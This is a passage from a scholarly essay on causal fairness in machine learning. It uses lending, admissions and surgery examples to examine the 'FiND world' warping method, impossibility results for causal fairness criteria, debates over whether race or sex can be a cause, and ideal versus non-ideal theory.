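A lending example with repayments shows what the AUC leaves out. Suppose that, in hundreds of euros, a bank gains 10 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 30 on every default. If p is the chance of repayment, the average profit on a loan is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

which is zero at a chance of 75%, so a bank that wants to avoid losses sets its cut-off there. With men as the baseline, the four applicants compare as follows.

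| Applicant | Real chance | FiND chance | Average profit on paper | Average profit in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 60% | 75% | 0 | −6 |
| Jonas | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth | 70% | 85% | +4 | −2 |
| Emil | 65% | 65% | −4 | −4 |

A bank that uses real chances lends only to Jonas. If it uses FiND chances, it lends to Clara, Jonas and Ruth, and expects to gain 4 but loses 8 on average. Even if its model is perfectly accurate about the FiND world, the loan to Clara loses 600 euros on average, so the old trade-off between fairness and accuracy becomes one between fairness and money.

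The conflict between the criteria also returns. If the bank lends to 100 women like Clara and 100 men like Jonas, about 60 of the women and 75 of the men will repay. A regulator who checks predictive parity against actual repayments will find a gap of about 15 percentage points, and the bank can only answer that the regulator should judge the loans by repayments in the fair world instead.

The bank's owners could cover the loss if the bank is profitable enough, or the bank could spread it over its customers. If half of its borrowers are like Clara and half are like Jonas, it breaks even when it earns about 14.4 on each repaid loan instead of 10. Jonas would then pay noticeably more for his loan, and a competitor that uses real chances could win him back by offering the old price. The first bank would be left with borrowers like Clara and would need to earn 20 on each repaid loan. So a single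 bank can't easily adopt the FiND standard, though a law that bound every lender would remove this particular difficulty.

The bank could instead raise the cut-off for everyone. At a FiND chance of 82.5%, it loses 3 on the least promising woman it accepts and gains 3 on the least promising man. If it has similar numbers of such women and men, this is the most profitable cut-off that treats them alike. But the bank now refuses both Clara and Jonas, and Jonas would have got a loan from a bank that ignored the FiND world.

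The loan may also harm Clara. People who default can lose the home or car they borrowed for, and they usually find it harder and more expensive to borrow again. Suppose that repaying the loan would benefit her by 20 and defaulting would harm her by 40. In the FiND world, where she has a 75% chance of repaying, the loan would benefit her by 5 on average. In the real world, where her chance is 60%, it harms her by 4 on average. By lending to her, the bank treats her fairly by the standard of Bothmann and colleagues but leaves her worse off, on average, than if it had refused.

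This doesn't mean the bank should refuse her for her own good. The loan may be worth more to her than these figures suggest, and most adults would resent a lender who made that judgement for them. But she does need to know the 60% figure. If the bank tells her only that she qualifies, or that her score is 75%, it is describing somebody with a higher salary. The bank would often do better to change the loan than the score, for example by spreading the repayments over a longer period so that she can afford them on her actual salary.

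### Society as the one who pays

Bothmann and colleagues use a court example to answer the question of who should bear the consequences. Ethnicity raises a defendant's chance of rearrest, perhaps through racial profiling, and society decides to "bear it as a whole society" rather than hold the defendant responsible. The same reasoning can be applied to loans. If society has made Clara poorer than she would otherwise be, it seems right that society, rather than Clara, should bear the cost of ignoring that difference.

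This is attractive as a principle, but replacing π with ψ in a bank's formula makes the bank, Jonas or Clara pay, rather than society. For society to pay, the state would have to do something more, such as guarantee the loans. If it covered half of the bank's loss on each default by a woman like Clara, the bank would lose 15 instead of 30 and break even on her loan. This would cost taxpayers an average of 600 euros per loan. Clara would still need her own insurance, because defaulting would hurt her as much as before.

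In the courts, it matters a great deal why rearrest rates differ. If the whole difference comes from police stopping members of one group more often, releasing those defendants leads to more arrests but no more crime than releasing anyone else, so there is hardly any burden. If part of it comes from differences in offending, the burden falls on individual victims rather than society as a whole. Nobody asked them to accept it, and a state that releases defendants on the basis of FiND chances would owe them protection or compensation.

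The reply therefore works best as a condition. A society can justifiably choose to disregard real differences in risk if it also arranges who bears the resulting losses. Bothmann and colleagues leave that arrangement to politics. It should be added to their three questions for society, about merit, protected attributes and treatment, because it can affect whether the person the rule was meant to help benefits from it.

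### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel asked more generally whether obeying a causal definition of fairness leads to results that anyone would want. Their example is an imaginary college with a limited number of places and 100,000 applicants from two racial groups. Applicants in one group have had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers both their preparation and their test scores. The college knows only each applicant's race and test score. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates, but they differ in how much they value admitting more students from the disadvantaged group, from not at all to a lot.

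For each causal definition examined in the study, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group, and every stakeholder would have preferred it. Under counterfactual fairness, and under a path-specific version that blocks only the influence of race through test scores, the best permitted policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

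The lottery follows from a neat argument:

1. Find the applicants with the best chance of admission, and suppose they belong to the first group.
2. Fairness requires that their chance stay the same, on average, if they had belonged to the second group.
3. In the second group they could have had any test score, so the average runs over everybody there. An average can equal the highest possible value only if every number in it does. Everyone in the second group must therefore have the best chance too.
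4. The chance of any other applicant in the first group must also equal an average over the second group, so it is the same again.

If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

Their main theorem extends the first finding beyond this college. It covers stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth accepting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but who may disagree about how to weigh one group against the other. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, counterfactual fairness or either of two related criteria is worse for all of these stakeholders than some other feasible policy. "Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a population picked at random has zero probability of being one.

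The reason is easiest to see for one of the related criteria, which requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The policies that stakeholders like best accept people from the top of each group's ranking down to some cut-off. Equal rates among those who would graduate tie one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The rates among those who would not graduate will therefore be equal only by coincidence. One weaker criterion, which concerns only rejected applicants, can be an exception to the theorem, but it fails in common cases, including this college.

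### Does the theorem reach the FiND world?

The FiND world isn't among the definitions listed in the theorem, but the theorem seems to cover it, because a decision based on true FiND merit satisfies counterfactual fairness. But both results depend on some uncertainty about what would have happened to each applicant. A student with a given score must have been able to get a range of scores as a member of the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if race simply added the same number of points to every score, a college could satisfy fairness with a separate cut-off for each group, without holding a lottery. They consider such cases unusual.

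Warping assumes a case of this kind, because keeping each student's rank means that the first score determines the second. Neither result applies if this assumption is true and there is only one score. The results also don't apply if the assumption is false, because the warped decisions then aren't counterfactually fair. Silva showed, in reply to Rosenblatt and Witter, that no data can settle whether the assumption is true.

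A policy can escape the theorem and still have bad consequences, so FiND decisions are worth checking directly. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, compare two ways of distributing a scarce treatment. One adjusts everybody's benefit to what it would be without an unfair effect of sex, then uses a single cut-off. The other leaves the benefits as they are and sets a different cut-off for each sex. They find that the two select the same people as long as the adjustment doesn't change anyone's rank within their own sex. Using FiND merit then amounts to setting separate cut-offs, and can be an efficient way to combine good results with equal shares.

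Basing decisions on a fair world can still lead to more deaths, as the example of cancer surgery shows. Women in the example have regular screening, so doctors find their tumours earlier and they are less ill. Severity is measured from 0 to 1, and surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by a third of that number. If a hospital can operate on half of its patients and chooses those who benefit most, it treats 75% of the men and 25% of the women, and surgery saves about 125 of every 1,000 patients. If it instead ranks women by the benefit they would have had with men's severity, it treats half of each sex and saves about 116, so about nine more patients die. It also turns away men whose chance of survival would have risen by 23 percentage points and operates on women who gain 10. No score calculated in the adjusted world would reveal the extra deaths.

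With several features, ranks within a group can change, and FiND decisions can then be wasteful in the way the theorem describes. When Paula and Karin compete for a bank's last loan, Karin is 4 percentage points more likely to repay, but Paula gets the loan if men are the baseline. If the bank gave it to Karin instead, it would lend to the same number of women and lose less money. Anyone who cares only about repayments and the number of women with loans would prefer that.

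A supporter of the FiND world can object that the theorem leaves out whether people are treated as they deserve. On this view, Paula has more merit, and passing her over would wrong her even if everyone else were better off. The theorem's stakeholders value who gets accepted and what happens afterwards, but not whether the treatment was deserved. They must also agree on who is worth accepting, which seems natural for a college that benefits from every graduate but less so for a bank. A shareholder who looks at Clara's −6 and a campaigner who thinks she is owed the loan disagree about this. The theorem therefore doesn't refute people who hold that fair treatment matters for its own sake. It is a problem for those who support causal fairness because they expect it to help disadvantaged groups, since causal fairness gave those groups fewer places in the college example.

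### Changing the goal instead of the rule

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend dropping the constraints and including the value of diversity directly in a college's goal. Later work has mostly accepted their result and tried to accommodate it. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes another imagined world as the standard, one in which the college doesn't exist. It compares each group's graduation rate in that world with the rate under the college's policy. Many efficient policies can satisfy this standard, so it avoids the conflict, but it measures only what the college adds and doesn't correct for earlier disadvantage.

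In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) explore changing the goal. They call a goal fair if a decision-maker who knew the features that ought to matter would gain nothing from also knowing the protected attribute. In one of their examples, grades are a noisy measure of ability and biased against one group. Under counterfactual fairness, the college again can't use them, because the noise could have turned out differently for the same student in the other group. Jørgensen and colleagues would correct the grades for the bias and admit the students who then look most able. The FiND standard leads to much the same policy here, since group membership doesn't affect ability itself and the task is to estimate ability as well as possible.

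They also simulated a mathematics department that admits half of 100,000 applicants and wants as many graduates as possible. They made its goal fair by deducting 0.07 of a graduate for each student admitted from the majority.

| | Original goal | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

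The department loses 97 graduates and admits 2,057 more minority students. These numbers show the department what it is giving up, which an AUC from a warped world does not, so it can decide whether the change is worth it. Of the additional minority students, 394 graduate and 1,663 do not. As with Clara's loan, whether the change is good for those 1,663 depends on what happens to people who get the chance and then fail.

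## Can race or sex be treated as a removable cause?

Any estimate of a FiND world, or of its cost to a bank, depends on a claim about what sex causes, such as that being a woman lowers Clara's chance of repaying by 15 points. Some statisticians deny that sex can be a cause in the sense their methods require. Other critics argue that race and sex partly consist of the inequalities that causal diagrams list as their effects. If they are right, removing those effects also removes their supposed cause, and the FiND world may be incoherent.

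### "No causation without manipulation"

Statisticians often define the effect of a treatment on a unit u, such as a person, as Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), where Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the unit's outcome with the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is its outcome without it. Suppose a benefactor raises Clara's income by 10,000 euros. If her chance of repaying a loan is 70% with the money and 60% without it, the effect is 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but researchers can give the money to people chosen at random and compare their average outcome with that of the people not chosen.

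Experimenters can't assign people a sex or race as they would assign a treatment. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin expressed this restriction on what counts as a cause in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". According to Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Holland's reason was that a unit, such as a person, would no longer be the same unit if its attribute changed. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) reports that David Cox similarly called gender an intrinsic property of the individual in most situations.

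A second difficulty is that people have a race and a sex from birth. Their schooling, jobs and savings come later, so a researcher who holds these constant removes part of the effect she wants to measure. Kohler-Hausmann compares the problem to asking how many people would have used Washington's Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead of Donald Trump. The election would have had to go differently, so we can't change the president that morning and leave the past alone.

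Judea Pearl, who developed the theory of causal diagrams, rejects the slogan. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. The example shows that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it, but it leaves open which change we should imagine. Pearl concedes that exercise, diet and surgery may affect an obese person's health differently, yet he still considers the effect of obesity well defined. "If Clara were a man" is at least as ambiguous. If everyone began treating her as a man today, her income would at first stay the same and her chance of repaying would be 65%. If she had been born a boy, her chance of repaying would be 75%.

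### Swapping the name on a résumé

Greiner and Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker as the unit and perceived race as the treatment. Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can change what an employer believes about it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known study of this kind. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Improving a résumé also raised callbacks more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

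Because the names are randomly assigned, the experiment provides strong evidence about employers and satisfies the slogan. But it measures only what happens after the employer sees the name. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on whether we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events.

The choice of when the treatment begins can also matter in court. In a case against the sheriff's office of Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert for the Justice Department used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected warnings, citations and arrests. The judge found the evidence unsatisfactory, partly because the expert had not controlled for factors such as a driver's manner towards the police. Kohler-Hausmann points out that officers observe this manner only after they have stopped the driver, and that their perception of his ethnicity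 may influence what they record. Controlling for it could therefore hide discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so choices about when the treatment begins and what to control for can establish or discredit a legal claim.

### The Eddie Murphy argument

Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, takes her title from a 1984 television sketch. In it, Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". He gets a free newspaper in a shop, the passengers on a bus start a party once the last Black man gets off, and a banker lends him $50,000 without collateral, credit or identification. The sketch resembles an experiment in which only a person's race changes.

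She argues that such an experiment can't isolate race. On her constructivist view, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law produced America's racial categories. These categories consist of social relations and meanings, and skin colour is only a sign of who belongs to them. Two people of different races are therefore never "otherwise identical", because race also affects what everything else about them means.

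Segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may think less of a Black applicant's high-school diploma than of a white applicant's identical one. To isolate the effect of race, a researcher could give both applicants diplomas from a well-known, mostly white school, but the employer might then make different assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. Some cities have hardly any integrated schools to use as a seemingly neutral alternative. Kohler-Hausmann compares looking for the effect of race alone to trying to isolate the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions, language and culture.

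She still considers name-swapping studies valuable. In her view, they are convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the credentials used in these studies deserve the same response whatever their race. She defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Like "cowardly", "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so an estimated effect can't establish discrimination without a moral judgement.

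Requiring identical comparisons can also defeat a discrimination claim before defendants get the evidence they need to support it. In eighteen robbery sting cases in New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. A judge refused to order the government to hand over evidence about how agents chose their targets, partly because the defendants could not point to a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and had not become a target. Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in that case.

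Her argument is convincing against the idea that a neutral core of race remains once everything else is the same, but it doesn't rule out all causal comparisons. If an employer values a diploma less under a Black-sounding name, that is an effect of the name. The résumé study measured something similar when it found that better credentials helped applicants with white-sounding names more. A researcher therefore has to choose whether to count such changes in a credential's value as part of the effect of race or try to prevent them.

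### Sex in a causal diagram

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the criticism at modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism, so that we can change one without changing the others. Deleting the arrow from sex to income relies on this assumption.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think patterns such as the association of mathematics with men are part of what makes sex what it is, a relation they call constitutive. Catholicism is related to its practices in the same way. Suppose a diagram has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. If these were separate mechanisms, all Catholics could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and being Catholic would still mean what it does now. One Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all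 Catholics gave up their practices, Catholicism would become a different religion.

Applied to the FiND world, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A modeller may delete an arrow from sex only if sex remains the same thing afterwards.
2. Sex, as a social category, partly consists of patterns such as women's lower pay.
3. If a category partly consists of a pattern, removing the pattern changes the category.
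4. The FiND world removes such patterns.
5. Therefore, sex is no longer the same thing in the FiND world, and the modeller may not delete the arrows.

The first premise is too strong. The calculation works only if the remaining equations stay accurate, so a change in what sex means matters only if it alters them. For example, if women earned as much as men, employers and banks might also treat them differently in other ways, and an estimate that changed only their pay would then be wrong. This is a serious objection to the accuracy of the prediction, but it doesn't prove that the calculation is meaningless.

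Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the second premise with the example of attached earlobes. A university that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be discriminating in the sense that makes sex discrimination a special wrong, because no social hierarchy is built around earlobes. The example explains well why sex needs protection, but the reason for protecting something need not be part of what that thing is. For example, the law protects whistle-blowers because employers retaliate against them, but retaliation is not part of whistle-blowing.

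Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also don't offer a test for separating constitutive patterns from ordinary effects. They even leave open whether papal infallibility is part of being Catholic. The pay gap between women and men has changed a great deal over the past century without making "woman" a different category, so the gap's exact size can't be essential to the category. But the whole collection of such patterns might be essential, and the FiND world removes every one that affects the target.

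### When is a counterfactual about race true?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what has to be settled before a sentence like "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" can be true or false. One way to evaluate the sentence, from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, is to consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which Nora isn't Latina. The other is to change a variable in a causal model. Both require somebody to decide what being Latina is and what to keep the same.

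The answer can depend on what else we change along with a person's race or sex. Suppose a university rejected Nora, who went to a poor school because her parents lived in a mostly Latino district. If we change her ancestry but keep the school, the university may still reject her. If we change the school as well, it may admit her. Similarity to the actual world doesn't by itself determine which version is right. Kasirzadeh and Smart illustrate how vague similarity is with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, then there would have been a nuclear holocaust". The sentence sounds true, even though a world in which the button failed would be much more like ours than one after a nuclear war.

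Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue by elimination that counterfactual fairness seems to require a biological view of race. Sceptics deny that race exists, and constructivists, as Kasirzadeh and Smart describe them, keep the concept to fight injustice. That leaves the biological view, which they regard as scientifically outdated. They rule out constructivism too quickly, because a constructivist can ask what would have happened if society had classified Nora differently. Mossé and colleagues mention that a person's racial classification can change with location. Kasirzadeh and Smart also sometimes describe counterfactual fairness as changing someone's race and keeping everything else the same, but the definition includes the consequences of the change.

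Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on these arguments, is that developers should state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which similarities matter and whom their choice might harm. The claim that Clara has a 75% chance in the FiND world is true in the lending example because its equations specify what changes, what stays the same and which group is the baseline. With real data, a bank would have to defend each of these choices.

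### Warping without changing anyone's sex

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker cite Kohler-Hausmann and reply that their method requires no intervention on race or sex. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, they change only the mediators and the target. In the earlier example, the bank raises the recorded income of Maria, a past borrower, but she stays a woman. An employer could raise her pay, so income passes Holland and Rubin's test. Warping a defendant's prior arrests would likewise leave his race unchanged.

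This answers the slogan well but answers the constructivists only partly. The alternative method, fairadapt, does set a woman's sex to the baseline value, yet it would match Maria to the same man, and both methods require a decision about which differences come from sex. The bank warps incomes but not ages because of the arrows in its diagram, so it has assumed what sex causes before it changes any records. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker say that their assumption of a correct diagram may be optimistic and can't be tested.

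Even so, the constructivist objection is weaker against the strict FiND world than against path-specific fairness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann particularly object to separating the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects, which path-specific fairness often requires. A bank using the strict FiND standard disregards Clara's lower income whether it is an effect of being a woman or part of what being a woman means in her society. The bank only has to separate what is due to sex, in either sense, from what isn't.

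Kohler-Hausmann writes that living as a Black man in America formed every aspect of Eddie Murphy's person, including his education, humour and manner. If race has influenced everything about someone, there may be no part of them independent of race on which to base their merit in the FiND world. Warping uses ranks to avoid having to identify such a part, but a woman's rank can itself depend on how her society treats women. Her warped income is best understood as a convention for comparing her with men, since it doesn't show who she would have been.

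The imagined society also has a consistency problem. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that features and outcomes may be related differently in the FiND world, yet warping gives women the incomes and repayment patterns that men have now. Suppose a town has 100 men and 100 women, and 20 of the men and 5 of the women hold leading positions. Warping with men as the baseline raises the number of women in these positions to 20, so the warped world has 40 leading positions where the town has 25. If equal opportunity left the total unchanged, fewer than 20 men would hold one. The warped records can still put women and men on the same scale, but they don't predict what the town would look like if sex had no effect.

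### A world without race or sex?

If race consists of its social effects, it would not exist in a world without any of those effects. A constructivist could say that the protected attribute Leininger and colleagues keep in their FiND diagram is only a record of ancestry or anatomy, with no social meaning.

Some constructivists welcome the disappearance of race and sex. The philosopher Sally Haslanger defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates on the basis of bodily features it associates with a female's role in reproduction. By this definition, a world without subordination would have no women, though it would have just as many female people. Haslanger accepts this and considers creating such a world one of the aims of feminism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also want to end the association of mathematics with men, and they quote with approval the aim of transforming "the social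 meaning of social categories". On this view, the FiND world is meant to be one without race and sex, so their disappearance is not an objection to it.

The FiND world doesn't have to go that far, because race could still influence music, cooking or friendship, as long as these didn't affect repayment. Clara could also remain a woman in a narrower sense. If ancestry or anatomy determines who belongs to a group, someone can stay in it while her income and prospects change.

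Religion is a harder case, because some practices are plainly part of belonging to a religion. Suppose Samuel earns 40,000 euros and gives 4,000 to his church, which expects a tenth of every member's income. If each thousand euros he keeps adds one percentage point to his chance of repaying a loan, the gift lowers that chance by 4 points. Because religion is a protected attribute, the bank would have to imagine that he kept the money. It can easily do this calculation even though giving is part of his religion, which suggests that constitutive relations don't by themselves make a counterfactual incoherent. It is harder to decide whether a bank should credit Samuel with money he chose to give away, and classifying the gift as an effect of his religion or a part of it doesn't help.

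### Splitting race into parts or moving up a level

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes names, dialects and neighbourhoods. Researchers can vary one element at a time, for example by changing the address on a job application. Kohler-Hausmann objects that an element may not have the same effect when separated from the others. An address in a mostly Black district may lead an employer to assume one thing about a Black applicant and another about a white one. Sen and Wasow's approach gives clear answers about individual elements, but adding up their effects may not give the effect of race as a whole.

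The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) avoid calling race a cause. They ask how much of a health gap would remain if Black people had the same distribution of income, education and similar advantages as white people. Researchers could bring this about, for example, by giving each Black person a level drawn at random from the white distribution. In the lending example, 5 points of the gap between women and men would remain if women's incomes were drawn at random from the men's distribution. This calculation requires an estimate of how income affects repayment, but it doesn't require showing that sex caused the difference in income.

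Bothmann and colleagues could describe warping in the same way, as equalising a list of features between groups. They would then avoid much of the dispute about whether sex is a cause, but they could no longer justify listing income and leaving out age by saying that sex affects income but not age. They would need a moral reason instead. Random draws also don't determine a particular income for Clara, so warping would still need ranks to assign her one. Kohler-Hausmann also objects that race might affect health differently in a society where Black and white people were equally well off.

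Mossé and colleagues treat race as a cause, but at a different level from its parts. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because it is red, and nobody can change the colour from red to blue without changing the shade. Redness can still cause the pecking, as long as we don't put colour and shade in the same diagram as separate causes. Race can similarly summarise a person's ancestry, appearance and social position. As with any summary, nobody can change it without changing some of these, but it can still be a cause.

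The summary is useful only if different ways of changing the details have about the same effect. Any shade of red makes the bird peck, but a Black applicant who earns 20,000 euros and one who earns 90,000 have very different chances of repaying a loan. "The effect of race on repayment" has no single value until somebody chooses which people to compare. Mossé and colleagues accept that such choices involve moral judgements, and they want researchers to make them explicit. They also distinguish between explaining an outcome by a person's group membership and explaining it by the norms that make the group what it is. The swapping test changes membership, while the FiND world changes something closer to the norms, so it fits constructivism better than its causal vocabulary suggests.

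### Which effect of race?

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption shared by Kohler-Hausmann and many of the researchers she criticises, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt defines a range of effects on decision-makers and gives formulas for the two extremes:

all-else-equal effect = Σ<sub>v</sub> [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v)

within-race effect = Σ<sub>v</sub> ȳ(1, v) q<sub>1</sub>(v) − Σ<sub>v</sub> ȳ(0, v) q<sub>0</sub>(v)

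Here ȳ(1, v) is the average response to a Black person with other features v, and ȳ(0, v) is the average response to a white person with those features. The first formula uses the same mix of features, ρ, for both groups. The second uses each group's own mix, q<sub>1</sub> or q<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose prosecutors charge 20% of arrestees with short criminal records and 60% of those with long ones, whatever their race. Half of Black arrestees and a quarter of white arrestees have long records. The all-else-equal effect of race is zero. The within-race effect is 10 points, because prosecutors charge 40% of the Black arrestees and 30% of the white ones. If researchers randomly assign case files covering the relevant combinations of race and record, they can estimate both effects from the same experiment by changing how they weight those combinations.

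Choosing between the two effects can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on a Spanish-language campaign and found that Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate under the all-else-equal effect, but a clear preference under the within-race effect. A sceptic can object that the prosecutors in the example respond only to criminal records, so calling this an effect of race is misleading. A constructivist can answer that heavier policing, and the longer records it produces, are part of what being Black means in America. Leavitt considers both effects causal and leaves the choice to the researcher, who has to justify it.

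Leavitt's argument also assumes that membership in a racial group depends on actual or presumed descent, not on the features that usually go with it. A white man arrested in a poor, mostly Black part of Brooklyn is unusual, but he is still white. If this is right, Clara can have a man's income and still be a woman, so the FiND world is not a contradiction. But the effects Leavitt describes are on how people respond to a file, and they don't explain why Clara earns less.

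Between the two extremes, researchers can hold some features equal and let others vary. Studies of American health care do this when they compare Black and white patients with the same medical needs but leave differences in income as they are, because medical need can justify a difference in treatment but poverty can't. Leavitt cites several works, including one by Hu from 2026, which argue that research on the effects of race can't be separated from moral questions. The same criticism applies to the FiND world when its supporters present the list of features to warp as a discovery about what race or sex causes. A bank's data can help show how income affects repayment, but the bank still needs a reason to disregard a woman's low salary and count her age.

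## Is an ideal world a good guide in an unjust one?

Even if a bank can coherently imagine Clara as a woman in a world where sex has no effect on repayment, basing its loan decision on that world may be a mistake, because she and the bank live in this one. Political philosophers have argued about similar problems since 1971, when John Rawls distinguished ideal from non-ideal theory in *A Theory of Justice*. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone does what justice requires and that the society is rich and stable enough to have just institutions. Non-ideal theory deals with actual injustice, including what to do when others fail in their duties.

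Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought we need its principles to understand the more urgent problems. His just society is both a goal for political action and a standard for judging actual societies by how far they fall short of it. As a goal, it has to be realistic, which *Justice in Theory and Practice* explains as being compatible with people's ordinary failings and their society's history.

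Most fairness research takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. According to the survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), recent definitions of fairness largely start from a principle describing an ideally fair world, such as one where a protected attribute has no counterfactual effect. The FiND world fits this description well.

### From an ideal to a remedy

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticised this approach in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, two years before the FiND world appeared. They argue that researchers start with an ideal of fairness, turn it into a measure of how far reality falls short, and then adjust an algorithm to reduce that gap. They think each of these steps can go wrong.

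A picture of an ideal world may leave out some injustices. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every prisoner without looking at the cases. He treats them all alike, but he violates their right to a proper hearing, and some of them deserve release. Bothmann and colleagues call a treatment "arithmetically fair" if everyone receives the same, so they would have to condemn this judge for something other than unfairness, such as ignoring the prisoners' rights. That is reasonable, but it means a decision can be fair in their sense and still seriously unjust.

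The measure shows that a gap exists but not how it arose. At American universities, the proportions of white and Black students differ from what demographic parity would require, as do those of white and East Asian students. Discrimination helped produce the gap between white and Black students, whereas East Asian students have done well despite discrimination. A university that only wanted to close gaps would treat the two cases alike, as would one that used the strict FiND standard if ethnicity affected both groups' results. With white applicants as the baseline, warping could lower scores that East Asian applicants had earned despite discrimination.

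The remedy may also do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an earlier experiment with admissions data from a computer science graduate programme, in which an algorithm had to admit women and men at equal rates without using their sex. It favoured applicants in subfields popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This hurt women applying in machine learning, the subfield with the fewest women, and gave future applicants a reason to avoid it. Warping doesn't need to use subfield as a stand-in for sex, because it uses each applicant's sex directly. But a bank that warps its records still has to check what happens to its customers afterwards, since a loan based on FiND chances can leave a borrower like Clara worse off.

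The size of a gap doesn't settle who should correct it. If sex affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, a causal estimate can show how much women have lost. But it doesn't establish how much blame schools and employers each bear, or that a bank has to make up for the losses they caused. This question is easy to miss in ideal theory, which assumes that everyone does what justice requires, so nobody has to make up for other people's failures.

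Fazelpour and Lipton also worry that companies will use fairness measures to deflect criticism. Their example is Pymetrics, which sold hiring software it described as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. A bank could make the same claim about a warped model.

### Starting from actual wrongs

Fazelpour and Lipton took much of their argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), she starts from people's complaints. People can recognise a wrong without knowing what a perfect society would be like, much as a patient can know she is ill without a theory of health. Investigators should then look for the cause, decide who is able and obliged to change it, and try a remedy. Anderson still uses ideals, but as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, which she would revise if the solution failed.

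She uses colour-blind policy to illustrate the danger of the other approach. If a just society would ignore race, ending every race-conscious policy seems to bring us closer to it, even though some of these policies counteract discrimination. The FiND world doesn't lead to this particular mistake, because a bank has to record people's race or sex to remove its effects.

Charles Mills made a harsher accusation in his 2005 article *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*. He accepted that every theory has to leave out details, which he called abstraction. But he objected to idealisation, which adds falsehoods, such as describing a country built on slavery as a cooperative arrangement for everyone's benefit. He argued that idealised theories suit the people whose lives are already closest to the ideal, mainly well-off white men, by making oppression look like a minor departure from a basically fair system.

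A developer who builds a warped world can't ignore oppression in this way, because she has to estimate how much sex or race has disadvantaged people. But a loan officer who sees only the figure of 75% for Clara learns nothing about how employers treat women. *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2020) examines formal models of injustice and rejects Mills's distinction as unhelpful. *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (2025) describes a continuum between ideal and non-ideal theory, not a sharp line. The warped world would be somewhere in the middle, because it is based mostly on men's real incomes and repayments.

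Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, doubts that we need a picture of perfect justice. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Eighteenth-century opponents of slavery could see that abolishing it would make their societies more just, although many other injustices would remain. Likewise, a bank doesn't have to imagine what anyone would earn in a FiND world to see that a rule that predicts repayment equally well and excludes fewer women would be better than its minimum-income rule.

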